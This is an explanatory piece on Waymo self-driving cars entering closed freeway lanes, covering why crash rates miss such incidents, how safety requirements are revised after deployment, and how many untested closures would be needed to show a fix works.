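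Waymo told the Associated Press that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), so an injury rate could not have given a warning. A car travelling at speed through a closed lane is a hazard even when no worker is there, but a crash rate includes only the cases that end in a collision.

The ban and the 82% reduction are therefore compatible. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle one rare situation badly, and adding more miles on ordinary streets would make that situation harder to see in the average. Judging the freeway problem requires dividing the number of incursions by the number of closures the cars met. Thirteen incursions in 100 closures would be a much worse record than thirteen in 100,000.

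### Changing the requirements after an incident

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after deployment. Online monitoring checks during use whether the component still meets its requirements, and switches to a backup if it does not. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still right. They describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use in clinics revealed a hazard the designers had not listed. The system correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The team went back to its hazard analysis, since these cases would have met a requirement that covered only correct diagnoses.

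The construction zones also require going back to the beginning, to add "travelling at speed in a closed lane" to the list of hazards with its own permitted rate per closure. The two causes in the recall report lead to different requirements. Failing to recognise a closure needs a perception requirement, such as detecting a line of cones far enough ahead to stop or change lanes. Giving priority to another hazard is a planning error that a perfect cone detector would not prevent, so it needs a rule about which risks, if any, justify crossing a line of cones.

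Waymo's planned remedy had parts of both kinds. CBT News lists better detection of work areas, software changes to keep cars out of them, and new operating procedures for freeway closures. The procedures could help even when the software fails. For example, if road authorities announce closures in advance, the company can keep its cars away from them, which in effect narrows the ODD.

The new requirement should cover more than the exact situation that went wrong. Potter reports that California's regulator wants proof that the cars can deal reliably with construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the road. Cones, flares and a patrol car weaving across the lanes produce quite different images for a detector, but all three are signals not to proceed as usual. If developers add only images of cones to the training data, the car may still fail when it encounters flares.

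Recordings of the incidents are valuable for training, but developers can't then use them to show that the problem is solved. They need to test the model on enough closures that were not used in development. Suppose the cars used to enter one closure in 50. Even if an update changed nothing, they would have a 36% chance of passing the next 50 closures without an incursion. Ruling out the old rate with 95% confidence would take about 150 closures without an incursion, and supporting a limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. Several cars passing the same cones on the same night would count as little more than one car passing them.
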